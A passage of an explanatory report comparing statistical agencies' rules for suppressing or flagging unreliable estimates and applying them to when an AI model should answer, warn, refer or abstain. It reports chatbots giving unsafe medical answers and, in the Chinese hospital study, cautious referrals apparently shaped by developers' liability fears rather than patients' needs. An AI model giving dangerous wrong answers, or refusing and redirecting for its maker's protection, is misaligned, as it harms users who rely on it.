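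ECLAC has kept the CV but added a second version of it, the logarithmic CV, which is gentler on small percentages. For a proportion *p* of up to one half, it is the ordinary CV divided by −ln(*p*). The two blood-pressure estimates then come to 11% and 15%, and both are below ECLAC's limit of 17.5%. So an ordinary CV limit rejects both estimates, the logarithmic limit accepts both, and the NCHS rule accepts one. (ECLAC would still have grounds to reject them, because it also has a 20% limit on the ordinary CV.)

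Statistics Canada chose confidence intervals as the main measure of accuracy for the detailed questionnaire in its 2021 census, which went to a quarter of households. According to Savard (2021), in *Inference for Census Long-Form Weighted Counts*, users can easily draw correct conclusions from an interval if the agency has calculated it properly. In simulations with 500 samples from an artificial region of 7,804 people, the standard method's 95% intervals for very small counts contained the true value too rarely. A modified method did better in most cases, but still fell short when everyone in a household shared the characteristic. Replacing the coefficient of variation with an interval therefore doesn't help if the interval is too narrow.

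### Rates and counts

A percentage can't exceed 100%, but a rate may have no upper limit. A hundred people can make 150 visits to a doctor in a year. Agencies also quote rates on different scales, such as deaths per 100,000 people or per 1,000 births, so a limit of "5 points" would mean something different for each. Parker, Talih and colleagues (2023), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*, therefore left out the absolute width. NCHS now publishes a rate if it meets three conditions:

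- The numerator and the denominator each have a sample size, and where relevant an effective sample size, of at least 10.
- The relative width of the 95% interval is no more than 160%.
- In surveys with a complex design, there are at least 8 degrees of freedom; otherwise the clearance official decides.

The conditions for counts are the same, without the denominator.

Death rates come from a register of all deaths, so there is no sampling error. But the number of deaths in a county still varies by chance from year to year. NCHS assumes that it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, in which the standard error is the square root of the count. The CV is then √count/count, or 1/√count. For 20 deaths it is 22%, and for 10 deaths it is 32%. (NCHS gives 23% and 33%, which match 19 and 9 deaths, the highest counts that fail.)

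Until then, NCHS had suppressed death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths. CDC applies the new standards to deaths from 2023 onward. A national rate based on 15 deaths would have been too unreliable for the 2022 tables but acceptable for the 2023 tables, although 15 deaths are no more informative than before. The new minimum is also the limit used to protect confidentiality in counts of births and deaths.

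The 160% limit never affects a simple death rate. Ten deaths give an interval from 4.8 to 18.4, whose width is 136% of the count, and larger counts give intervals that are narrower relative to the count. The limit matters for rates with additional sources of variation. In simulations modeled on a survey of doctors' visits, some rates needed as many as 30 sampled visits to meet it. The previous rule for health care surveys also required at least 30 observations, and staff called it the "30/30 rule" because it combined that minimum with a CV limit of 30%.

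### From a CV to a minimum count

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes so many figures from its Labour Force Survey that it can't calculate a coefficient of variation (CV) for each. Instead it sets a minimum number of respondents, derived from the highest CV it will accept.

Suppose that *x* of the *n* people in a simple random sample are, say, unemployed fishermen, so the proportion is *p* = *x*/*n*. Dividing its standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), by *p* and squaring gives:

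CV² = (1 − *p*)/*x*

For a small group, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so CV² is about 1/*x*. The size of the whole sample has dropped out, and the precision depends almost entirely on how many members of the group the survey happened to reach. In a survey with a complex design, the variance is larger by the design effect, so CV² is about the design effect divided by *x*. Rearranging gives the ONS formula:

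minimum count = design effect / CV²

ONS sets the design effect to 1 and the highest acceptable CV to 20%, which gives a minimum of 1/0.2² = 25 respondents. For the version of the survey that follows the same people over time, the design effect is about 1.1. This gives 27.5, which ONS rounds down to 27.

The minimum applies to the number of people who answered the survey, not the number they represent. If fewer people respond, each respondent represents more of the population, so an estimate of "10,000 people" might rest on 20 respondents instead of 30. A minimum set on the population estimate would not reflect that drop, because the estimate would still be 10,000.

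### Agencies' cut-offs compared

At a CV of 30%, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 30%, or about 59%, of the estimate to either side. For an estimated poverty rate of 10%, the interval runs from 4.1% to 15.9%, so the upper end is almost four times the lower one. The next table repeats the calculation for other CV limits that agencies use. Its last column gives the approximate number of respondents who must have the characteristic to meet each limit, according to the ONS formula with a design effect of 1.

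| Highest CV | 95% interval around an estimate of 10% | Respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | 6.8–13.2% | 37 |
| 20% | 6.1–13.9% | 25 |
| 30% | 4.1–15.9% | 11 |
| 33.3% | 3.5–16.5% | 9 |
| 35% | 3.1–16.9% | 8 |

The US Census Bureau applies the 30% limit to a product's key estimates as a group. Under its *Statistical Quality Standard F1*, a product has a serious problem when most of its key estimates have a coefficient of variation above 30%, so nearly half could exceed the limit without breaking the rule.

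Statistics Canada has had at least two scales for rating an estimate's reliability by its coefficient of variation (CV). Its *Quality level guidelines based on the CV of a particular estimate* allow release without a warning up to a CV of 16.5%, call for a warning up to 33.3%, and advise against release above that. Its *Quality indicators*, an archived table, grades estimates from A to F. An estimate with a CV of 20% is "marginal" on the first scale and "acceptable" on the second. At a CV of 34%, an estimate is "unacceptable" on the first scale, while the second only calls for caution.

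Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, uses two population limits for each country in its labor force survey, listed in *Reliability limits*. It doesn't publish an estimate below the lower limit, and it adds a warning to an estimate between the two. The limits depend on the size and design of each national sample, and they can change abruptly. In 2011, both German limits were 50,000, so Eurostat would have withheld an estimate of 20,000 people in Germany. In 2012, both fell to 5,000, and the same estimate could appear without a warning.

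| Agency | What it measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| NCHS, percentages | Sample size and interval width | Sample below 30; interval of 30 points or more; relative width over 130% if the interval is wider than 5 points |
| NCHS, rates and counts | Number of events and interval width | Fewer than 10 events; relative width over 160% |
| Census Bureau | CV | Over 30% for most key estimates |
| Statistics Canada, guidelines | CV | Warning from 16.6%; release not advised above 33.3% |
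| Statistics Canada, archived grades | CV | Caution from 25%; not published above 35% |
| Office for National Statistics | Respondents in the group | Warning up to 25 |
| Eurostat, France, 2014 | Estimated number of people | Warning below 40,000; not published below 20,000 |
| Gutiérrez, for ECLAC | Several measures | CV over 20%; logarithmic CV over 17.5%; sample below 100; effective sample below 68; fewer than 50 cases |

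The cut-offs are hard to rank because crossing them has different consequences at different agencies. A Canadian estimate above the upper limit may still appear if the user insists, and a British one below the minimum appears with shading. A low limit that triggers a warning may result in less information being withheld than a high limit that triggers suppression.

### Where the numbers come from

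ONS wrote its formula after reviewing how its own teams decided what to publish from the Labour Force Survey and a related annual survey. It found that the teams used different rules for no clear reason. Suppose an estimate rested on 12 respondents. The Population Statistics team, with a minimum of 30, would have suppressed it. The Regional Economics Team, with a minimum of 10, would have published it without a warning. The Policy Evidence and Analysis Team would have published it with shading, which it used for 3 to 29 respondents. In a reply to a member of Parliament, ONS would have suppressed it, because the limit there was a CV of 20% and the estimate's CV would be about 29%.

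The formula made the rules consistent but doesn't justify them, because someone still has to choose the CV limit that it converts into a number of respondents. ONS gives no reason for choosing 20% over 15% or 30%.

Gutiérrez reconstructs the rules of one national office in the same way. The office wanted at least 15 clusters, so that the standard statistical approximations would begin to hold. With 10 households in each cluster, the minimum sample is 150. The survey's average design effect was 2.5, so the minimum effective sample is 150/2.5, or 60. For a proportion of one half, that gives a logarithmic CV of about 18.5%, which became another limit. These numbers all follow from the 15 clusters and the features of the survey. The rules also include a 30% limit on the ordinary CV and a minimum of 40 cases, which Gutiérrez doesn't derive. Statisticians don't agree on what a good CV is. According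 to a textbook Gutiérrez cites, a statistician might reasonably call 2% good and 9% unacceptable, depending on the survey.

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) can give a technical reason for part of its rule. In its simulations, the 95% intervals for very small samples sometimes contained the true rate less than 95% of the time, so below some minimum the agency can't trust the interval it would use to judge the estimate. But Parker and colleagues note that a minimum of 10 events roughly matches the 30% limit on the CV that the agency used in the past, so tradition played a part. NCHS (2023) tested its standards for rates in a separate evaluation. For percentages, Parker and colleagues explain why the rule needs both an absolute and a relative width, but they don't derive the limits of 5 points, 30 points and 130%.

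Agencies could also justify suppressing an estimate by how readers might use it. In slides for a federal research conference in October 2022, Parker listed arguments for and against suppression. An infographic or a social media post has no room for a standard error, readers may misinterpret a weak estimate, and their mistakes can damage the agency's reputation. Researchers who need a suppressed figure can usually calculate it from public data. On the other side, an imprecise estimate can still be informative, and small groups may never reach the usual standard even though officials need to make decisions about them. In the blood-pressure table, for example, both suppressed estimates are for minority children.

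Both sides appeal to the consequences of publishing or withholding, but none of the cut-offs above is based on a value for those consequences. *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Planning Hierarchical Bayes Small Area Estimates* (2018) counts each suppressed cell as a loss proportional to the number of people it describes. A survey planner can then choose a sample large enough to keep the loss small, for example below 1%. This method accounts for what readers lose when a figure is missing, but not for the harm from a wrong figure, and it takes the reliability limit as given.

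Agencies measure uncertainty with methods based on theory and simulation, but their cut-offs are largely conventions, so a designer of an assistant can't adopt 20% or 30% as an established safe level. The cut-offs are still useful to readers because they are public and the same for every figure, which lets a reader find out which standard a published number has met.

### What a sampling rule misses

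All the measures so far concern chance variation, mostly **sampling error**, which arises because a survey reaches only part of the population. **Non-sampling error** comes from any other source, including nonresponse, misunderstood questions and processing mistakes. It can be large even when the CV is small.

Suppose an agency invites 10,000 people to take part in a survey and 4,000 respond, of whom 10% have asthma. The standard error is about half a percentage point, the CV is under 5%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.1% to 10.9%. The estimate would meet every cut-off based on sampling error in the table of agencies. But if 15% of the people who didn't respond have asthma, the true figure for all 10,000 is 13%. Inviting more people would narrow the interval but leave it centred near 10%.

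The Census Bureau therefore has separate limits for its surveys. It sees a serious problem if any of these apply:

- Fewer than 60% of the selected households or businesses respond.
- A survey that returns to the same people loses more than 5% of them between rounds.
- Fewer than 70% of respondents answer a key question.
- The survey covers less than 70% of a population group that matters for a key estimate.
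- The combined rate, which multiplies response, answers to the question and coverage, is below 50%.

A survey that only just met the three separate limits would still fail the combined one, because its combined rate would be 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 29%. Rates of 80% on all three give 51%, which barely passes. The Census Bureau's *Quality Standards Metrics Definitions* describes a public table that reports four of these rates alongside the CV.

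A CV measures the size of the error, but a response rate only indicates a risk of it. A survey with a 40% response rate can be accurate if the people who didn't respond resemble those who did. The Census Bureau waives its limits if a study shows that the bias is acceptable. Some of its checks can't be done by formula, so staff must also ask whether the survey defined its main concepts clearly and whether the key estimates fit what is already known about the subject.

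Problems of this kind can prevent the release of a whole survey. In July 2025 the Australian Bureau of Statistics announced that it would not release its 2023–24 Survey of Income and Housing. MacroBusiness' *Australia's economic statistics fly blind* (2025) reported that the agency blamed problems with data collection and said that efforts to fix them had failed to bring the data up to its standards. Many of the figures could have passed a rule based only on sample sizes and intervals.

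NCHS acknowledges that its standards leave out non-response and measurement error. Readers of other statistics often get even less information. According to an opinion article in Significance, a statistics magazine, agencies typically don't quantify the errors in official economic figures and hardly mention error in their news releases.

An assistant's answers can also go wrong in both ways. If a designer asks a model the same question ten times and gets several different answers, the variation is a warning, like a wide interval. But if the training text repeats a popular mistake, the model may give the same wrong answer all ten times, and that agreement would be as misleading as the narrow interval in the asthma survey. So the designer also needs to check answers against known facts, using questions like those users ask, and find out which kinds of question the check leaves out.

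## Choosing what the user receives instead

Agencies and laboratories can publish a weak result with a flag, replace it with a coarser but more reliable one, run another test, send the person to someone better placed to judge, or withhold the result and say why. An assistant can do all of these when an answer falls short of its designer's standard, and it can also ask the user a question before it replies. The best choice depends on what people do when they receive a wrong answer, a warning or no answer.

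### Flagging or suppressing

NCHS suppresses weak estimates, while the National Survey of Children's Health, which the Census Bureau runs for another federal agency, mostly flags them, although its rule is a modified version of the NCHS one. *Online, interactive data query estimate suppression and precision alert criteria*, from the Data Resource Center for Child and Adolescent Health, explains how the survey's public website applies the rule. The website shows a dash when the sample is below 30 but otherwise suppresses nothing for unreliability. If the 95% confidence interval is wider than 20 percentage points or 120% of the estimate, it shades the figure and adds a note to interpret it with caution.

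The two rules give different results for the blood-pressure estimates in the previous section:

| Group | Estimate | 95% interval | NCHS | Children's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.5% | 0.1–1.6% | Publish | Shade |
| Black | 2.0% | 0.3–6.4% | Suppress | Shade |
| Asian | 0.9% | 0.0–5.1% | Suppress | Shade |
| Hispanic | 2.5% | 1.4–4.1% | Publish | Publish |

Readers get two of the four figures under the NCHS rule, without warnings, and all four under the children's survey's rule, three of them with a warning. The figure for white children gets a warning because that rule has no exception for intervals that are narrow in absolute terms. Some readers may therefore distrust a figure that shows quite precisely that the condition is rare.

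The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is more willing to publish. Under its Labour Force Survey guidance, ONS suppresses an estimate only if it is based on fewer than three people, to protect confidentiality. It shades estimates based on three to 25 people and adds a footnote saying they "should be used with caution". By the ONS formula, the coefficient of variation is 20% with 25 people and 58% with three, but both estimates get the same shading and footnote. Statistics Canada has a stronger warning for its worst estimates. It advises against publishing them, and anyone who does so anyway should add that conclusions based on them "will be unreliable, and most likely invalid".

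The Census Bureau states that its policy is "not to withhold data that are available" unless releasing them would violate confidentiality. This policy appears in a disclaimer for custom tables, data files and similar products with serious problems other than sampling error, such as a very low response rate. The Bureau generally supplies these products only on request and recommends them only for research or evaluation. It is more lenient when the problem is sampling error. The Bureau can release a product whose key estimates mostly have high coefficients of variation if it notes the problem, urges caution and explains why the release is worthwhile. One acceptable reason is that readers may benefit from knowing that a value is extremely high or low.

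Practice can differ even within one agency. *Department of Health Agency Standards for Reporting Data with Small Numbers* (Washington State Department of Health, 2018) lists the rules of several CDC programs. Under these rules, CDC would have suppressed a survey estimate with a coefficient of variation of 40% in *Health, United States, 2016*, but would have published it with a warning in its 2014 tables on health insurance.

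One reason to suppress a figure instead of shading it as a warning is that the shading can be lost when someone copies the number into a spreadsheet or a news story. A user may likewise pass on an assistant's answer without the caveat. Suppression also protects readers who don't understand the warning. The Washington State Department of Health advises analysts to consider adding a flag even beside a confidence interval, because some readers may not know what the interval means.

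The case for flagging is that the reader knows what the figure is for and the agency doesn't. An estimate too rough for comparing two counties may still show that both have a problem. But the Washington guidance warns that a table becomes less useful as the share of flagged or suppressed figures grows. Likewise, if an assistant adds a caution to every reply, the caution no longer helps the user tell weak answers from strong ones.

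A flag for imprecision is also the wrong response to bias. Under the Oregon Office of Health Analytics' *Small Numbers Reporting Guidelines* (2024), a biased sample may require suppression, with a message such as "not available due to selection bias". If a designer knows that an assistant's source is consistently wrong in one direction, "I'm not certain" would understate the problem.

### Coarser answers

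Agencies can often avoid both flags and gaps by giving less detail. The Washington guidance recommends combining several years, merging categories or covering a larger area. In one case, analysts found that yearly county asthma figures were too small to show by both age and sex. They considered how readers would use the figures and kept age rather than sex, because many prevention programs targeted particular age groups and none treated the sexes differently.

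An assistant that isn't sure of a treaty's year can give the decade. This is enough for someone who wants to place the treaty in history, though not for someone checking a footnote. A list of possible answers differs from a coarser answer because the user has to choose from it, and people may not be able to.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than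 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the people who weren't assigned a chatbot.

Part of the loss occurred when people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations. But the chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 39% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the suggestions.

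Another part of the loss came earlier, when users first described their problem. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of these, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The result suggests that a good question can help a patient more than a longer list, though these models are now old and newer ones may ask better questions.

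### What follows a wrong answer

Chatbots have often given wrong medical answers, some of them dangerous. When the researcher Nicholas Tiller tested five chatbots with 250 health questions, just over half of the answers were correct (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He judged one in five of the wrong answers dangerous, or nearly one in ten of all answers. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led study of 888 answers from four chatbots, rated 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama 3.

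People often act on what a chatbot tells them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of them reported following its advice, and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. The figure was 59.5% in a comparison group that had talked about hobbies.

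However, the researchers filtered out harmful replies before participants could see them, so the trial can't show what happens when the advice is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and many said they would follow advice that could harm them. But they were only reporting what they would do, and findings on such intentions are mixed. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, describes experiments in which people intended to follow a chatbot's advice less than a physician's.

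In Bean and colleagues' transcripts, two users acting out a scenario described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. None of these studies followed real patients who had acted on a wrong answer to see whether it harmed them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* similarly notes that a study of self-diagnosis with ChatGPT found misleading answers but didn't measure misdiagnoses or delays in treatment. A designer can therefore measure how often an assistant is wrong, but has to estimate how much harm the errors do.

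### Do warnings work?

General warnings seem to have little effect. TRR 318, a German research center, describes an experiment in which people received advice from an AI system that made mistakes. Telling some participants to question every piece of advice hardly changed how much they used it. Luettgau and colleagues also told their participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution, and three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem still followed it. Everyone in that trial got the warning, so it can't show whether more people would have followed the advice without it. Agencies' flags are general warnings too, and ONS recommends shading without offering evidence that readers heed it.

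Warnings about a particular action may work better. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital, where some patients were randomly offered a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share who left with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share of visits that included a test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%.

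Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on those who did was much larger than the average effect of the offer. Chen and colleagues estimate that using it lowered prescribing by 27 points and raised testing by 16. But they randomized access to the chatbot rather than the warnings, so something else in the conversations may have contributed. The warnings were also about the drugs, and a patient might react differently to a warning that the chatbot itself could be wrong.

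*But it sounded confident* says designers should aim for users who trust a chatbot enough to consider its suggestions but remain critical enough to check them. A warning is more likely to achieve this if it names the doubtful part and a way to check it. A user who reads "I'm sure about the drug but not the dose, which is printed on the package" knows to check the dose on the package, which they wouldn't learn from "AI can make mistakes."

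### The cost of "ask a doctor"

Referral is the safe choice in an emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* notes that advice that understates the urgency of a problem can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while advice that overstates it mainly increases the use of health services.

But in the Chinese experiment, extra spending on tests offset the savings on drugs, so total spending stayed about the same. The researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term, but they couldn't tell whether the extra tests were useful or the missing prescriptions unnecessary. Patients with access to the chatbot were also less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although some of these survey estimates are imprecise. In the following months, the drop in prescribing faded but testing remained 1.6 points higher.

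Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of legal liability. A developer could be sued over a drug that its chatbot recommended, but the patient and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. A designer should therefore check whether a referral helps the user or only protects the company.

Laboratory staff know from their own work that uncertain results can burden patients. More than half of the Madrid thyroid patients who had surgery had no malignancy. For some of them, surgery was the only way to find out, but they still had to undergo it.

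### When a statistical agency withholds the main figures

In October 2023, ONS suspended its Labour Force Survey estimates, the usual source of the UK's employment and unemployment figures. Response rates had been falling for years, and the problem had become severe in the data collected for August. ONS told users it had suspended the estimates because they had become more uncertain, and it offered a substitute series.

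To build the substitute, ONS started from the survey's last accepted figures, for April to June. It then assumed that employment had since grown at the same rate as the number of people on payrolls, and unemployment at the same rate as the number claiming benefits, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of experimental Labour Market Statistics*. This allowed ONS to keep publishing headline figures, but the method had weaknesses. For example, payroll records leave out most self-employed people, and not everyone looking for work claims benefits.

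The substitute also had far less detail. The Institute for Employment Studies, a research organization, canceled its usual briefing on the release because it had no data on how different groups were doing (Institute for Employment Studies' *October Labour Market Statistics* (2023)). ONS broke the October series down only by age and added regions in November (SPICe Spotlight's *How is Scotland's labour market performing?* (2023)). The suspension also affected bulletins on workless households and on young people who are neither working nor studying. Users including the Bank of England, which uses ONS data when it sets interest rates, had to rely on other evidence.

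ONS now publishes the survey's estimates again, but labels them "official statistics in development" and advises extra caution with estimates of change. From 2024, publications based on the survey also lost their accredited status, a mark of quality. Repairs take time because the survey interviews each household five times. ONS said in January 2026 that some changes need at least 15 months to feed through fully into the estimates. Withholding the figures until every repair had taken effect would have left users without them for years.

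ONS gave a reason for the gap and offered the best figures it could produce by another method, under a different name. An assistant that can't give a reliable answer can likewise explain why and offer a related fact that it does know, provided it makes clear that this is not what the user asked for.

### Who is left without an answer

The same minimum sample size applies to every group, but small groups fall short of it more often. The 2024 National Survey of Children's Health received 51,375 completed questionnaires, or about 1,000 per state. A group that makes up less than 3% of a state's children will usually have fewer than 30 children in that state's sample. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 National Survey of Children's Health* recommends not presenting figures for samples that small.

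Small numbers also affect the published figures. Statisticians weight the responses so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. The survey had enough American Indian and Alaska Native children to weight them as a separate group only in Alaska and Oklahoma, and enough Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander children only in Hawaii. In other states, the statisticians combined both groups with children of two or more races. They also combined Black children with that group in 19 states, and Asian children with white children in 21. The weights for each smaller group therefore don't usually add up to its true population.

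To reduce the gap, the U.S. Census Bureau suggests pooling several years of data. It also provides a wider definition that counts children who belong to a group alone or in combination with another race. More than half of Indigenous children are identified as multiracial, so this definition greatly increases the number counted. A map of the gaps can also show an agency where to collect more data.

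An assistant may have similar gaps, for example on rare diseases or small towns. If it abstains whenever it knows little, people who ask about these subjects will get fewer answers. Lowering the standard for these subjects would give them more wrong answers. A better remedy, as with a survey, is to add information, such as by connecting the assistant to a specialist database.

Abstention can also burden some users more than others, even when they ask the same question. "See a doctor" is less useful to someone who can't afford one. A wrong answer may also harm that person more, because nobody is likely to correct it. *Solidarity or Segregation?* warns of a plausible but not yet fully established risk that people with poor access to care might accept a chatbot's reassurance in place of a professional's advice.

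An assistant might also abstain more often with some groups of users than with others. The ChatGPT Health study cites research that found general-purpose models change their medical recommendations when given a patient's race or sex. An evaluator can test separately whether models also change how often they abstain, by sending the same questions with different descriptions of the user and comparing both the abstentions and the errors.

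### Searching for answers that don't exist

For many questions, looking up the answer is better than giving up. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested whether searching also helps when a question has no answer. They collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for length and subject. One unanswerable question was who won the 2030 World Cup, and its answerable counterpart was where the last World Cup took place. Nine models answered every question twice, once from memory and once with up to ten searches of Wikipedia.

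Searching raised the share of answerable questions that the models got right from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of correct abstentions on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose score fell by more than half. The table shows the average share of correct abstentions with and without that model.

| Type of question | All nine models: no search | All nine models: search | Without Hermes: no search | Without Hermes: search |
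|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing detail | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |

Searching didn't help the other eight models much on any type of question. It made almost no difference on questions whose answer nobody knows, and slightly worsened responses to questions that had a false premise or lacked a detail. It also doubled the average cost of each correct response, counting both the searches and the text that the models read and wrote.

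One explanation is that people write mostly about what they know, so a search rarely turns up a page stating that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models found for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. The six models in this part of the study abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the documents indicated that there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all the documents seemed to support one. However, the researchers didn't assign the documents at random, and the questions whose documents indicated no answer may have been easier to recognize as unanswerable even without those documents.

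The Minecraft study described earlier used questions whose answers were missing from the documents, so a search could show the model that its sources didn't contain them. This can explain why five retrieved passages usually improved abstention in that study, even though the result above points the other way. Both studies found that more searching can do harm. With o4-mini, correct answers stopped improving after about seven searches, while correct abstentions kept falling. Xie and colleagues also found that telling six models they could abstain raised correct abstentions from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered correct answers by 1.5 points.

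All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures will have changed. An assistant should search only when an answer probably exists, and should limit its attempts.

### One question, seven replies

Suppose someone asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and taking it with some blood pressure drugs can harm the kidneys. The best reply depends on what the user has told the assistant and how reliable the assistant's knowledge is. The replies below are invented.

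| Form | Reply | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | "It's best to avoid ibuprofen with lisinopril. It can raise your blood pressure and may harm your kidneys." | The user has named the drug, and the assistant has proved reliable on questions like this |
| Flagged answer | "Regular ibuprofen is a poor choice with lisinopril. I'm less sure about a single tablet, so check that with a pharmacist." | The main point is reliable, and the user can check the doubtful part |
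| Coarser answer | "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so be careful with it whichever tablets you take." | The general statement is reliable and is enough for the user's decision |
| Question | "Which tablets do you take, and do you have any kidney problems?" | The answer depends on something that the user knows |
| Search | "The leaflet for your tablets advises talking to a doctor before taking ibuprofen." | A trustworthy source exists and the assistant can reach it |
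| Referral | "You have kidney disease and take five medicines, so ask a pharmacist before you take any ibuprofen." | A mistake could be serious, and the user can reach someone who knows more |
| Withholding with a reason | "I can't tell which tablets you mean, so I don't know whether ibuprofen is safe with them. The name should be on the package." | No partial answer would be reliable, but the reason helps the user take the next step |

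An assistant can combine these forms, for example by asking for the name of the tablets and then checking the leaflet. If it withholds the answer, it should also suggest what to do in the meantime, because a person in pain may take the ibuprofen anyway. Here, it should suggest waiting until a pharmacist has checked. If the user mentions chest pain or a sudden, severe headache, the assistant should tell them to get emergency help before it addresses the ibuprofen question.

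## Setting the cut-off from the cost of errors

The assistant should give a plain answer to the ibuprofen question only if it is reliable enough on questions of that kind. How reliable it must be depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Agencies leave this comparison out of their cut-offs, but C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for classifiers is based on it, and Kalai and colleagues apply that rule to language models.

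### The basic rule

Give the assistant 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error, where L is the **error penalty**. If its answer has a probability *p* of being correct, then answering earns on average:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−L) = *p* − L(1 − *p*)

Abstaining earns 0, so the assistant should answer when *p* − L(1 − *p*) is above 0. Rearranging gives:

answer if *p* > *t*, where *t* = L/(1 + L)

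Kalai and colleagues call *t* the **correctness threshold**. The last column of the table shows an assistant's average score for answering when it has an 80% chance of being right.

| Error penalty L | Threshold *t* | Correct answers needed to make up for one error | Average points at *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

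The same rule can be written as a reward for abstaining. Adding L to every score and dividing by 1 + L gives 1 for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error, and the best choice stays the same. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, answering gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

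Solving the formula for L gives L = *t*/(1 − *t*). A designer who requires 99% certainty is treating one error as 99 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

The threshold applies to each answer, not to the average. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are 99% likely to be right and the other half 81%. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which seems to meet the threshold for L = 9. But each answer in the better half earns 0.9 points on average and each one in the worse half loses 0.9, so the assistant would have done just as well by never answering, and better by giving only the answers that were 99% likely to be right.

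Some wrong answers to a question can also do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an elevator's capacity limit, which is dangerous to overstate. Suppose that an assistant loses 99 points for overstating the limit and 1 point for understating it. If its errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, the average penalty is 50 and the threshold for answering is 98%. If nine in ten of its errors are too low, the average penalty is 10.8 and the threshold falls to 92%, so the assistant can answer more often.

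### When no answer has a cost

The basic rule treats an abstention as harmless, although a person who gets no answer may have to pay for a doctor's visit or go on guessing. If abstaining costs *a* points, the assistant should answer when *p* − L(1 − *p*) is above −*a*, which gives:

answer if *p* > (L − *a*)/(1 + L)

If an error does harm L = 9 and silence does harm *a* = 1, the threshold for answering falls from 0.9 to 0.8. If silence does as much harm as an error, the assistant should always answer.

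Suppose a hiker has to choose between two paths before dark and will toss a coin if the assistant declines to answer. With L = 9, tossing the coin earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9, or −4 points on average, so *a* is 4 and the threshold is (9 − 4)/10, or 50%. The threshold is 50% for any L, because an answer that is more likely to be right than a coin toss helps however serious a mistake would be. The assistant should still tell the hiker how doubtful the answer is, because the hiker may also be able to wait for help.

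Abstaining can also have positive value. If the assistant passes the question to a pharmacist who usually settles it, abstaining might be worth half a point, which raises the threshold for L = 9 to 95%.

The penalties in the next table are invented, because research on harm from wrong answers doesn't yet supply real ones.

| Question | L | *a* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an acronym stands for, out of curiosity | 1 | 0 | 50% |
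| The year of a treaty, for a footnote | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Whether two medicines are safe together, with a pharmacist nearby | 19 | 0 | 95% |
| The same, with no pharmacist within reach | 19 | 3 | 80% |
| The same, and nobody would notice a bad reaction | 29 | 3 | 87% |

In the last two rows, poor access to care first lowers the threshold because declining to answer does more harm, then raises it again because errors do more harm too.

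### Two cut-offs in the laboratory

A medical test can miss a disease or find one that isn't there, and one mistake usually does more harm than the other. *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests* (Coste and Pouchot, 2003) therefore proposed separate cut-offs for "negative" and "positive", with a **grey zone** between them where the result is inconclusive. The zone is wider when people with and without the disease have more similar test values, when the measurement varies more, and when doctors can tolerate fewer mistakes.

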